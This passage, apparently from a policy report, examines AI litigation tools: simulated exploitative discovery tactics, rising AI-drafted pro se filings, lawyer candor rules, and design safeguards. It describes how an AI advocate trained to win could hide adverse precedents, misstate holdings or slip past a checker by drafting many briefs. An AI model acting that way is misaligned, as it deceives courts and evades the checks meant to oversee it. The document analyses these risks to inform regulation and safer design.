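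The results do not suggest that training made exploitation worse, either. The trained agent won most often but scored far lower on exploitation than the untrained language model and the hand-written strategy. Its success also depends on how it is measured, because when all four agents played each other, the hybrid did best against every opponent, and the trained agent had an advantage only over the hand-written strategy, its training partner.

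The exploitation score is also a poor test of abuse. Two sides with equal fees would each get 0.35 points from the first term and, if their burdens were equal and large, nearly 0.25 from the second. An evenly matched lawsuit could therefore nearly reach the 0.6 threshold before anyone offered to settle. An agent that spends almost nothing can also get a very high score, because the formula divides by its own fees.

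Badhe writes that stricter sanctions reliably reduced exploitation, but the average score barely changed, going from 24.6 to 25.7 as the judge's sanction tendency rose from 0.10 to 0.90, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The hybrid and the language model scored somewhat lower under the strict judge than under the permissive one, while the other two agents scored higher.

Badhe acknowledges that the simulation used no data from real courts. The simulated judge's habits never change, whereas a real judge might lose patience at the fifth request. LegalSim is most useful for showing that a series of moves can comply with every coded rule and still wear down an opponent. A court could test a draft procedure this way before adopting it, but the simulation doesn't measure how often AI advocates would behave like this.

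### More lawsuits, with more in them

Real federal courts are handling more civil cases in which someone has no lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions and organized mass litigation. The share involving someone without a lawyer rose from about 11% in 2005 to 2022 to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, and the number rose from about 23,000 a year to 41,490. Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs, while slightly fewer defendants represented themselves than before. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) counted 29,323 of these cases in 2026 as of May.

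Each case also adds more entries to the docket, the court's running list of what the parties file and what the judge orders. Before AI tools spread, self-represented cases in the 54 districts with full records averaged 16.9 entries in their first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, they averaged 23.3, an increase of 38%. In cases with lawyers, the average rose by 23%, from 18.2 to 22.5. Because there were also more self-represented cases, their total entries per court rose by 158%. Shah told Law360 Pulse, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that the filings seemed "heavier" and "maybe" had more pages, but the study counted entries and did not measure the length of filings.

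Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, but they did run an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits), 200 per year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. The rise in self-representation was also concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the early work is writing, and was almost absent in patent and securities cases.

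*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) uses prisoners' petitions as a comparison to try to rule out causes other than AI for the rise in self-representation. A new filing fee or a change in how clerks record cases would probably affect both prisoners' petitions and other cases in a district. Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more in other cases than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. The comparison is imperfect because about 90% of the prisoners' cases already involved someone without a lawyer, which left little room for a rise. Evidence from California's small claims courts, where people sue by filling in a one-page form, is more telling. Filings there did not rise, which is what one would expect if AI mainly helps with drafting.

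Other courts may be seeing the same change. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. The Federal Court of Australia assigned 861 self-represented proceedings to judges in its latest fiscal year, up from 477, though EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures do not link the increase to AI.

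Many of these people were probably using general chatbots not trained to win lawsuits, so the increase is evidence about the effect of easier drafting, not of optimizing for wins. An AI advocate built to win could draft just as easily, and its objective would favor as much drafting as helped it win.

### Why cheaper work can mean higher bills

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, distinguish what lawyers produce, such as motions and briefs, from what clients want, such as a resolved dispute. The result of a lawsuit often depends on which side's work is better. If AI makes both sides more productive, each may have to do more work to keep the same chance of winning.

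Curl and colleagues use discovery as their historical example. Searchable digital files could have made relevant documents much cheaper to find, but there were also far more files to request, and a party could bury the useful ones in a mass of others. Large American companies reported that their average litigation costs in major cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues accept that the evidence is too limited to show how much of this increase came from digital documents.

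A simple example shows how an arms race can start. Suppose a plaintiff and a defendant are fighting over $40,000. Each can do only basic work or also do extra work, such as filing more motions and document requests. If both do the same amount, the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning. If only one does the extra work, that side's chance rises to 75%, and the 25-point increase is worth $10,000.

Before AI, basic work costs $6,000 and the extra work costs another $12,000. Neither side does the extra work, because it costs more than it gains. AI then cuts all prices in half, so basic work costs $3,000 and extra work another $6,000. These are the average results, after costs:

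| | Defendant does basic work | Defendant adds extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff does basic work | Plaintiff gains $17,000, defendant loses $23,000 | Plaintiff gains $7,000, defendant loses $19,000 |
| Plaintiff adds extra work | Plaintiff gains $21,000, defendant loses $33,000 | Plaintiff gains $11,000, defendant loses $29,000 |

Each side is $4,000 better off adding the extra work, whatever the opponent does. Both therefore add it, the plaintiff's chance of winning stays at 50%, and each side spends $9,000, up from $6,000 before AI. Halving the price of legal work has left both sides $3,000 worse off and given the judge more to read.

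The result depends on how far prices fall. With these numbers, a cut of between one-sixth and two-thirds raises both sides' bills, while a cut of 90% lowers each bill to $1,800. Bills fall with the larger cut because the example allows only one round of extra work. If there were always something else worth filing, they might not fall. Curl and colleagues argue that if legal work became almost free, the main limit would be the time judges need to decide cases.

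The example also assumes that the extra work does not help the judge decide correctly. Sometimes it would help, since one of those motions might produce the email about the leaking roof.

The rise in docket entries is consistent with an early arms race, but both sides could be filing more simply because drafting is cheaper. Shah and Levy do not find that one side is reacting to the other. They describe an arms race as one possible future. In another, people use AI to sue government agencies faster than the agencies can respond. Curl and colleagues cite legal scholar Yonathan Arbel's prediction that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold, an estimate they call very rough but conservative.

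### When more cases are a good sign

Federal judges have called the surge an "existential threat" to the judiciary, according to *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, an alert for businesses from the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The same judges acknowledge that AI could give more people access to justice. If many people had sound claims they could not afford to bring, a successful tool would increase the number of lawsuits.

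There is some evidence for this view. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall as self-representation grew, so many of the new plaintiffs might not have sued otherwise. Outcomes have also changed little. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards, while the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%. Because there were more cases, the number of settlements more than doubled, from roughly 390 to over 900 a quarter. Some of those plaintiffs presumably got money they would not have had before.

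Defendants may have the most to gain. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of people sued over debts lose because they never respond, even though many of the lawsuits have no merit. A program that helped them respond would create more work for the courts, since undefended cases are easy to decide, but it would also stop some creditors from collecting money they aren't owed.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) used three features of the writing, including variation in sentence length, to flag complaints that looked AI-written. The measure is rough, and some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored high enough to be flagged. Among recent complaints that did not use a court's standard form, the flagged ones had about 37% more legal citations per thousand words. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the flagged complaints did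 no better in cases that reached a clear judgment.

Cohen-Sasson calls this access to drafting without access to remedies. A chatbot can supply citations, but a federal complaint mainly needs specific facts that support a plausible claim. A sycophantic chatbot might also encourage people to file weak cases. But 79.4% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the data before, compared with 70.2% of the others, so repeat filers do not explain most of them. The new plaintiffs may not be especially poor, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs who received a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

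These findings are compatible with the stable outcomes that Shah and Levy observed. Flagged complaints made up about 18% of the finished cases that Cohen-Sasson compared. If judges dismiss those cases 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about 1.3 points. Many recent cases are still pending, so the gap could change.

### How to tell access from abuse

The dismissal rate alone doesn't show how many claims were sound. A judge may dismiss a sound claim because the plaintiff sued in the wrong court, and a company may settle a worthless one because fighting it would cost more. Researchers could have experienced lawyers read a random sample of complaints, without knowing which ones AI had helped to write, and judge whether each described a real legal claim. They should also record why judges dismissed cases and whether the plaintiffs could have fixed the problem.

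They also need to know who is filing, because a thousand lawsuits from a thousand people who could not afford lawyers are very different from a thousand filed by ten people. Shah and Levy had only surnames to identify repeat filers, who seemed to account for a small part of the increase. They are now working with better records.

Detecting tactics like the document loop requires different data. Researchers would need to know how much each side spent compared with the amount in dispute, how often judges cut back each side's requests, and whether anyone used the documents obtained. If a firm's AI advocate makes opponents spend ten times as much as its own clients do, and almost none of the material appears in a motion or at trial, the requests are probably a way to apply pressure. Court dockets do not contain most of this information, so researchers would have to get it from law firms and their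 clients.

The best test of access would be for a legal aid office to offer an AI tool to a random selection of the people it has to turn away, then compare their outcomes with those of the rest. The comparison should include people who decided not to sue, since good advice sometimes prevents a lawsuit.

### Tools that judges already have

Under Federal Rule 26, discovery must be proportional to the needs of the case, including the amount at stake and the parties' resources. The rule also requires judges to limit unreasonably repetitive requests. A judge who looked at the company's requests together, rather than one at a time, could therefore stop the loop. But the customer would usually have to complain first, which costs money. Curl and colleagues also point out that if AI makes each document cheaper to review, a judge may decide that a larger request is proportional, so the total cost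 may not fall.

In American courts, the side that receives a document request normally pays to answer it, but a judge can also shift the cost to the side that made the request. The storage company would then pay the $7,000 it had hoped to impose on its customer. But the same kind of order could stop her from getting the email about the roof if she could not afford the search. Badhe suggests tying cost shifting to the ratio between the two sides' burdens, which might protect her better than a rule that always charged the side making the request.

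Making the loser pay both sides' costs, as English courts usually do at least in part, discourages weak claims but could intensify an arms race. In the $40,000 dispute, this rule would increase a party's gain from extra work from $4,000 to $10,000, because the work would also make the opponent more likely to have to pay both sides' costs.

Limits on quantity, such as those on the length of briefs, address the arms race more directly, because the court will not accept extra work from either side. The federal rules normally allow each side ten depositions, which are interviews under oath before trial, but set no maximum for document requests. In complicated cases, a judge can appoint a special master, a neutral person who manages discovery so that the parties do not file repeated motions about it.

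Courts can use the ordinary rules against frivolous arguments to deal with meritless filings, including those from lawyers. Wilkins (2026), in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*, reports that three Florida judges criticized a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments". Courts can also restrict people who file persistently, often by requiring them to get permission first or to use a lawyer. In November 2026, a Florida appeals court barred a disbarred lawyer from filing anything more in his case without counsel. He had allegedly "flooded" the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated, according to Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*.

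Orders like this protect other people who are waiting for a judge. British Columbia appeal judge Susan Griffin similarly warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). But a court restricts someone only after that person has taken up its time. Restricting individuals also would not stop an AI advocate from making slightly excessive requests for thousands of clients, none of whom had done enough to justify an order.

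If most of the new lawsuits are sound, courts will need more capacity rather than more barriers. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist federal trial judges, or to new, faster procedures. Hiring enough judges would be expensive. Curl and colleagues cite Arbel's estimate that even if the United States spent all its civil legal aid money on the federal courts, their capacity would grow by at most 30%.

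## Do the candor rules reach what software leaves out?

In the storage case, the company's lawyer found the Missouri decision and then had to decide whether to cite it. An AI advocate could leave out such a decision before the lawyer ever sees it. Suppose the lawyer asks one for a brief arguing that the contract bars the customer's claim. The program retrieves 60 decisions, scores each by how much citing it would help the company, and passes the top ten to the component that writes the brief. The Missouri decision ranks 43rd. The brief cites eight decisions, all real and accurately described. The lawyer reads all eight, then signs and files the brief. The customer's lawyer doesn't notice the omission.

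An ordinary search tool could have the same effect by putting the decision on its ninth page of results. The lawyer has not hidden the decision, but the judge is as badly informed as if the lawyer had.

### What the lawyer knew

Rule 3.3 covers adverse authority "known to the lawyer". The Model Rules define "known" as actual knowledge, though a disciplinary panel may infer it from the circumstances. In *Tyler* the inference was easy, because Cyrus had personally handled the missing case. The storage company's lawyer has never heard of the Missouri decision and so has not broken the rule. Even if the brief had falsely stated that Missouri courts always enforce such clauses, the lawyer would not have made the false statement knowingly.

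The answer changes if the lawyer read a log listing the decisions that the program left out. The answer is less clear if the program provided a log and the lawyer chose not to open it. A panel might conclude that the lawyer suspected the program of dropping some unfavorable decisions, but that is different from knowing about this particular decision. Frankel complained that lawyers avoid learning facts that would restrict what they may do. A filtering program could keep lawyers equally ignorant of the law, even if they never meant to avoid learning it.

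Rule 3.3 may still apply later, because its duties last until the case ends. A lawyer who comes across the decision while preparing for an appeal must disclose it then.

### Competence and supervision

Model Rule 1.1 requires the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a case reasonably needs. A lawyer can break this rule unknowingly. Missing a decision by the state's highest court on a very similar clause looks like poor research, whatever software the lawyer used. With proper research, the lawyer would have found the decision, and Rule 3.3 would then have required the lawyer to disclose it. In principle, the two rules together cover the omission.

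In practice, lawyers owe competence mainly to their clients, and this client has no reason to complain, since it may have won because of the omission. Some states also set a lower standard. Under the State Bar of California's published text, a lawyer breaks Rule 1.1 only by failing to perform competently "intentionally, recklessly, with gross negligence, or repeatedly". One careless search would probably not count, though fifty briefs from the same faulty tool might count as repeated failure if someone connected them.

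Rule 5.1 makes a firm's managers responsible for reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers follow the conduct rules, and Rule 5.3 extends this to the nonlawyers who help them. If a firm bought its AI advocate for its advertised win rate and never tested whether it finds adverse decisions, the managers may have broken Rule 5.1 even if the lawyer who signed the brief did not break Rule 3.3. A regulator would only have to examine the firm's precautions, not what the lawyer knew about one decision. But the regulator would need a reason to investigate, and neither rule specifies how many adverse decisions a tool may miss.

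Rule 5.3 is also hard to apply to software because its drafters had people in mind. A lawyer is responsible for a nonlawyer's specific misconduct only if the lawyer ordered it, approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage. If a paralegal had found the Missouri decision and thrown it away, the lawyer would not be responsible for that act either, unless the lawyer knew about it.

The ABA applied these rules to generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For court filings, it calls for lawyers to review the AI's output and correct its errors, including any failure to include controlling authority. That covers the storage company's brief almost exactly. But the opinion is advice about existing rules, so it cannot remove the knowledge requirement from Rule 3.3. A lawyer would also have trouble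 noticing a missing decision without repeating the research, which would use up much of the time the tool had saved.

### Reasonable inquiry

Under Federal Rule 11, anyone who signs a court paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. The rule does not depend on actual knowledge, so an honest belief does not excuse a lawyer who made no inquiry. Many states, including Missouri, have similar rules.

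Rule 11 would reach the omission if the Missouri decision left the company with no argument. If the court had held, for example, that no storage company may ever use such a clause, a reasonable search would have found that ruling, and the brief's main contention would have no basis. In the original example, however, the company can argue that storage contracts should be treated differently. That argument is nonfrivolous whether or not the brief mentions the decision, so the lawyer's certification may well be true.

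In *Golden Eagle Distributing Corp. v. Burroughs Corp.* (1986), a federal appeals court reversed Rule 11 sanctions that a trial judge had imposed on a law firm, partly for failing to cite contrary decisions. The appeals court did not read the rule as requiring lawyers to search for everything that might count against them and then judge whether it did. Several judges disagreed and wanted the full court to rehear the case. The decision leaves omitted authority to Rule 3.3, which applies only to what the lawyer knows.

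An opponent who wants sanctions under Rule 11 must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. A judge can also raise the problem without being asked, but in either case someone has to notice the omission.

### California's new wording

In August 2025, the California Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider writing the bar's AI guidance into the state's conduct rules. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a Comment 3 to Rule 3.3. Lawyers would have to "verify the accuracy and existence of cited authorities" and ensure that none is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context", including any that came from AI.

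The drafting committee left this text unchanged after a first round of public comments. A second round closed on August 6, 2026. The changes still needed approval from the State Bar's board and then the California Supreme Court. In September, the California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) described them as upcoming.

Comment 3 covers only authorities that a brief cites. The rule itself would still require disclosure of adverse authority "known" to the lawyer. The storage company's lawyer, who checked all eight citations, would satisfy both.

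Checking citations can still uncover some omissions. Lawyers use a citator, a database that lists later decisions mentioning a given case, to see whether the case is still good law. If the omitted decision discusses one of the eight cases in the brief, it will appear on that list. Whether the lawyer finds it therefore depends on how the decisions refer to each other:

| Problem in the brief | Would checking every citation reveal it? |
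|---|---|
| A cited decision does not exist | Yes, within seconds |
| A cited decision exists but the quotation is invented | Yes, if the lawyer searches the decision for the words |
| A cited decision does not support the point | Only if the lawyer reads it carefully |
| An omitted decision overruled a cited one | Yes, a citator should flag it |
| An omitted decision discusses a cited one | Probably, if the lawyer reads the later decisions |
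| An omitted decision has no link to any cited one | No |

An AI advocate that picked citations to maximize wins might favor cases with no link to the Missouri decision, because a judge who looked those cases up would be less likely to find that decision. The AI could do this even if no one told it to hide anything.

Another proposed comment, to California's Rule 1.1, might reach further. It would require professional judgment over all aspects of a lawyer's use of AI, including "inputs and outputs". The program dropped the Missouri decision between input and output, so the decision appeared in neither. But "all aspects" could include how a program chooses which decisions to show the lawyer.

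California has also passed SB 574, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), no court paper may contain a citation that a responsible attorney has not "personally verified". An earlier version also required the attorney to have read the authority. A lawyer who reads a whole decision may learn about opposing cases it discusses, which confirming that the citation is correct would not reveal. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) nevertheless describes the amendment to this provision as slight.

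According to Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, the law firm Holland & Knight thinks verification may include checking that a case is still good law and supports the point. It also notes that the duty covers every citation, including those from a junior lawyer or an old brief.

Two other parts of the statute might cover omissions. Lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify the accuracy of AI outputs, not only their citations. If the storage company's lawyer asked whether Missouri courts enforce such clauses and the program answered yes, the answer would be inaccurate because of the decision it left out. A one-sided brief in which every sentence is true is harder to call inaccurate. The statute also prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. Deciding whether a case is directly adverse requires legal judgment,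 so a lawyer who leaves that entirely to a program has arguably delegated the practice of law. But the statute applies to systems that generate content, so it may not cover a tool that only ranks search results.

Lawyers must also tell the court when they have used generative AI for a document. The notice might prompt a judge to do extra research. But if nearly every brief carries the same notice, it will not help the judge identify those that leave something out.

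Other states are relying on guidance. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include one on diligence and verification. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports that a proposed advisory opinion in Florida would keep AI agents from negotiating claims, taking depositions and doing anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. If choosing which precedents to disclose calls for that judgment, an agent that dropped the Missouri decision would be doing the lawyer's work.

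A rule could cover omissions by requiring lawyers to make a reasonable search for controlling authority that goes against their clients. English barristers must already take reasonable steps to put all relevant decisions before the court. If a barrister's software left out a decision, a regulator could ask whether relying on that software was reasonable, without having to prove what the barrister knew. But a duty of candor would then punish some honest mistakes, and lawyers with small practices might have to pay for a second research tool to show that they had searched properly. For this search, a more modest rule could simply bar lawyers from relying on a tool built to favor their clients.

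### Should the rules mention AI at all?

Some people who accept the duty to check citations object to a rule that singles out AI. Midpage's *Public Comment on Proposed Amendments to the California Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) argues that Comment 3 could imply a weaker duty for citations from other sources, and could lead regulators to ask which tool a lawyer used instead of whether the lawyer checked. Midpage would prefer a comment that applies "regardless of how the authority was identified" and separate guidance on particular tools, which the State Bar could update more easily.

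Midpage sells AI research tools, so it has an interest in rules that don't make lawyers nervous about using them. The first objection also seems weak, because the proposed comment covers all cited authorities and mentions AI only as an example. But Midpage is right that AI tools differ. Some write from patterns learned in training, while others retrieve real documents and base their answers on them. Midpage cites a randomized trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues in which work done with a retrieval tool contained substantially fewer invented citations than work done with a model without retrieval. A rule that discouraged lawyers from using any kind of AI could make their research worse.

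A neutral rule makes sense for invented citations, because a nonexistent case is equally false whether it came from a chatbot or an associate. It makes less sense for omissions. Midpage points out that no research method finds every relevant authority. A lawyer using an ordinary database will miss some cases that help the client and some that hurt, while a lawyer whose tool scores cases by their effect on winning will mostly miss the ones that hurt. Even if both work equally hard and check every citation, only the second would regularly give judges a one-sided account of the law. A regulator would therefore have good reason to ask which tool the lawyer used and what its developers had rewarded. Midpage's alternative wording would not help, since it too covers only cited authority.

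Others think the California draft doesn't cover AI enough. The court had specifically asked about agentic tools, which can carry out a series of tasks without a prompt for each one. Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* criticizes the draft for never using the term. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does address agentic tools. These tools make it harder for a lawyer to know what was left out, because an agent may search, discard cases and write the brief before the lawyer reviews any of it.

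The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn raises a similar problem about evidence in *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes*. Pfefferkorn calls the proposal a good start but wants it to cover deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. A lawyer might unknowingly offer a fake recording, or fail to challenge one from the other side. Rule 3.3 forbids offering evidence that the lawyer knows is false, so it does not cover a fake that the lawyer believes is real, just as it does not cover a precedent that the lawyer never saw.

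### Why courts mostly catch invented cases

The new rules concentrate on citations because invented ones keep turning up in court. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which an airline argued that an injured passenger had sued too late, and the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and told the judge, who later fined the passenger's lawyers $5,000 and dismissed the claim as late. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which had several hundred entries by the end of 2025.

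Courts have continued to find fake citations. In July 2026, Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026) reported that a court had sanctioned a lawyer and referred the matter for possible discipline. A June 2026 order in Mississippi sanctioned lawyers on both sides of one case, so opposing counsel cannot always be relied on to catch mistakes.

The penalties vary widely. A New York federal judge imposed case-terminating sanctions, which end a case without a decision on its merits, over false AI citations. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. But a Los Angeles judge fined a lawyer for the insurer State Farm $999.99 over nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations. Law360's *State Farm Attorney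 Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* notes that a $1,000 fine would have required notice to the State Bar.

Responsibility can also be hard to divide when several lawyers work on a brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated conduct rules but sanctioned only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute but still accepted responsibility for its errors.

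Cases involving AI-invented citations are good evidence that lawyers file work they have not checked, but poor evidence that AI tools are optimizing for wins. A language model can invent a citation because it has learned what citations look like, and the citation reaches the court because the lawyer did not look it up. This is mainly a failure of competence, though it becomes a failure of candor if the lawyer discovers the error and defends it.

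Inventing a decision is also a bad way to win. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an invented decision raises the storage company's chance of winning from 40% to 70% if nobody looks it up, but lowers it to 10% if somebody does. If the customer's lawyer and the judge each independently have an 80% chance of checking, the invention goes unnoticed only 4% of the time, and the company's overall chance of winning is about 12%. A program that chose briefs by accurately forecasting the result would reject this one, but it would choose the brief that omitted the Missouri decision if the omission was likely enough to go unnoticed.

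As tools improve, invented citations could therefore become rare while omissions become more common. A regulator that measured candor by counting invented citations would see an improvement and miss the increase in omissions.

Charlotin's database can include only the fabrications that somebody caught. Some that went unnoticed have presumably fooled a judge and helped a client win.

### Real cases that do not say what the brief claims

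A brief can also cite a real decision for something the court never held. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases existed, but many did not discuss the topics the lawyer cited them for. The court fined the lawyer $10,000. It refused to make him pay the opponent's legal fees, partly because the opponent's lawyers had not noticed the problem until the court raised it.

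A program that checks only whether a cited decision exists won't catch a real decision that is misused. Suppose the storage company's brief cites a real Missouri decision as enforcing "a similar clause". That clause limited how much a customer could recover, while the storage company's clause prevents customers from suing at all. A busy judge who confirmed the citation and skimmed the first page might not see the difference.

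The misuse could come from careless summarizing, as invented citations often do, but it could also come from training. If training rewarded favorable descriptions of cases and rarely penalized them, an AI advocate would learn to stretch what cases held. One misdescribed case isn't enough to tell which happened. If a tool's mistakes were only careless, about as many should hurt its client as help. A law firm could take 100 errors from its AI advocate's drafts and count how many favored the client. If 90 did, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation.

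Existing rules cover misdescribed decisions better than omitted ones. California's Rule 3.3 forbids knowingly misquoting a decision, and proposed Comment 3 would require lawyers to make sure that cited authority is not misstated or taken out of context, even if they know of no problem. A lawyer can meet this duty by reading the decision and checking the brief's description against it, though this may take more time than the client wants to pay for.

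### When no lawyer signs the brief

Rule 3.3 applies only to lawyers. If the storage company's customer represents herself and her chatbot leaves out a decision that favors the company, she has not broken the rule, even if she knew about the decision. The company's lawyer will probably cite it anyway. Omissions are more dangerous when neither side has a lawyer. If two neighbors argue over a boundary wall with briefs from their chatbots, neither has a professional duty to mention precedent that hurts their own case, and the judge has to find it.

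Rule 11 and its California equivalent apply to anyone who signs a court paper, so a judge can sanction self-represented people for citing invented cases. But what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances, and judges can expect less from a tenant with a phone than from a lawyer with a legal database. SB 574 adds little to the duties of self-represented people, because its requirements to verify AI outputs and disclose AI use apply to attorneys, and its new citation provision mentions only attorneys as the people who must check citations. As more people sue without lawyers, a growing share of AI-written filings will come from people these attorney requirements don't cover.

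Applying the whole of Rule 3.3 to people without legal training would be harsh, because they may not recognize that a decision is directly adverse or know which courts' decisions bind the court hearing their case. A court could ask a simpler question on a form, such as whether they know of any decision that rejects their argument. This would reveal such a decision only if their chatbot had mentioned it and they answered honestly.

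The company that made the tool may know much more than any user about what the tool leaves out, because its developers decide how it ranks cases and whether its score depends on winning. But the conduct rules regulate lawyers, so a lawyer who relies on a bad tool can face discipline. The rules impose no duty of candor on the company, even if it designed the tool to favor wins, and SB 574 puts no duties on the makers of the tools it covers.

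Other laws apply to toolmakers, but they mostly protect customers. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service performed like a lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, and an order made final in 2025 restricted what it could claim. Such an order helps people who receive worse legal work than they paid for, but it doesn't help a judge when a tool works as advertised and wins by leaving out a precedent. States also prohibit the unauthorized practice of law, but those rules mainly concern who may give legal help, not whether the resulting brief is candid.

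A legislature could require companies that sell AI advocates to test how often their products omit controlling adverse authority and to publish the results. It would have to decide which companies to cover, since many people write court papers with general chatbots not designed for litigation. Published results would also help with the problem of knowledge. A lawyer who had read that a tool missed 30% of controlling adverse decisions would still not know about the Missouri case, but could hardly call using that tool alone a reasonable inquiry.

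## How could a legal tool serve the client without misleading the court?

The conduct rules put no duty of candor on the companies that build AI advocates, so a tool's candor depends heavily on how those companies design it. A developer can limit which briefs the tool may pick, keep forecasts out of the drafting, score the legal work instead of the result, or test the finished tool for omissions. A careful developer would probably do all four, because each measure can fail in a different way.

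### Limits that a likely win cannot override

In the earlier example, a penalty for getting caught could not stop the storage company's program from leaving out the Missouri decision when nobody was likely to notice. A hard constraint, by contrast, is a limit that a system may not cross whatever it would gain. With such a constraint, the program discards every brief that fails a set of checks, then picks the remaining brief with the highest predicted chance of winning. It would discard the brief without the Missouri decision before comparing chances, even if that brief had a 60% chance and the candid one 40%.

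Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, recommend this structure for AI in general, with competence as the goal and factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits on how a system may pursue it. They argue that a system graded only on outcomes cannot distinguish a good honest answer from a lie that works. If honesty were one more part of the score, a large enough benefit would outweigh it. Under their limits, a model may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a testimonial, and it refuses if no acceptable answer exists. A legal tool that refused the night before a deadline could cause the client to lose the case, so it would have to warn the lawyer early.

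Their paper is an argument without an experiment, and its definition of honesty is awkward for advocates. It treats "strategically incomplete" output as dishonest when the purpose is to win approval. Read literally, that would stop the storage company's lawyer from leaving out the Kansas decision, which Rule 3.3 allows. A legal tool needs a more exact list of limits. The conduct rules supply one, but software can check only part of it:

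| Duty | What software can do | What a lawyer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cite only real decisions | Look up each citation | Very little, if the database is complete |
| Quote accurately | Compare the quotation with the decision | Whether it misleads out of context |
| Describe decisions accurately | Flag claims that the decision does not seem to support | Whether the brief's reading is arguable |
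| Disclose directly adverse controlling authority | Search for candidates and identify the court | Whether a candidate is directly adverse |
| Offer no evidence known to be false | Point out conflicts with other documents | Whether the conflict amounts to knowledge |
| Tell the judge all material facts when the other side is absent | List facts in the file that the brief omits | Which of them are material |

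Even judges can disagree about the fourth duty, as they did in *Tyler*.

Software may also be worse at noticing a gap than at filling one. In *BRIEFME*, Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested language models on briefs filed in the US Supreme Court. When they removed a heading and marked the place, GPT-4o's replacements averaged 4.3 out of 5. When they didn't mark the place, another model, Llama-3.1-70B, found the right spot only 18% of the time. They also tested searches for a missing precedent, and the best method put it among the top five results in 31.5% of tests. Newer models probably do better, and the precedent test gave no credit for finding a different case that would have served as well. That test covered decisions that lawyers had cited in support of their arguments, so it is only indirect evidence about finding adverse ones.

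False alarms are another problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 briefs omit a decision that the lawyer must disclose. A checker catches 90 of them but also flags 180 of the other 900 briefs, so only a third of its 270 warnings are correct. If lawyers disclosed every decision it flagged, 180 clients would give up an advantage that the rules let them keep. Lawyers who got used to dismissing the warnings might dismiss the correct ones too.

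A program that writes many drafts can also get past a good checker. Suppose it writes 20 briefs that omit the Missouri decision, and the checker has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

If the surviving brief has the highest predicted chance of winning, the program will pick it. To prevent this, the program should search once for each case, before any drafting. The lawyer then decides which of the results are directly adverse, and the program must discuss those decisions in every draft. If the search finds the Missouri decision 90% of the time, the company's brief will omit it 10% of the time, no matter how many drafts the program writes. The check should also cover where the decision appears, because otherwise the highest-scoring brief may mention it in a footnote that the judge is unlikely to read.

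### Keeping the forecast away from the draft

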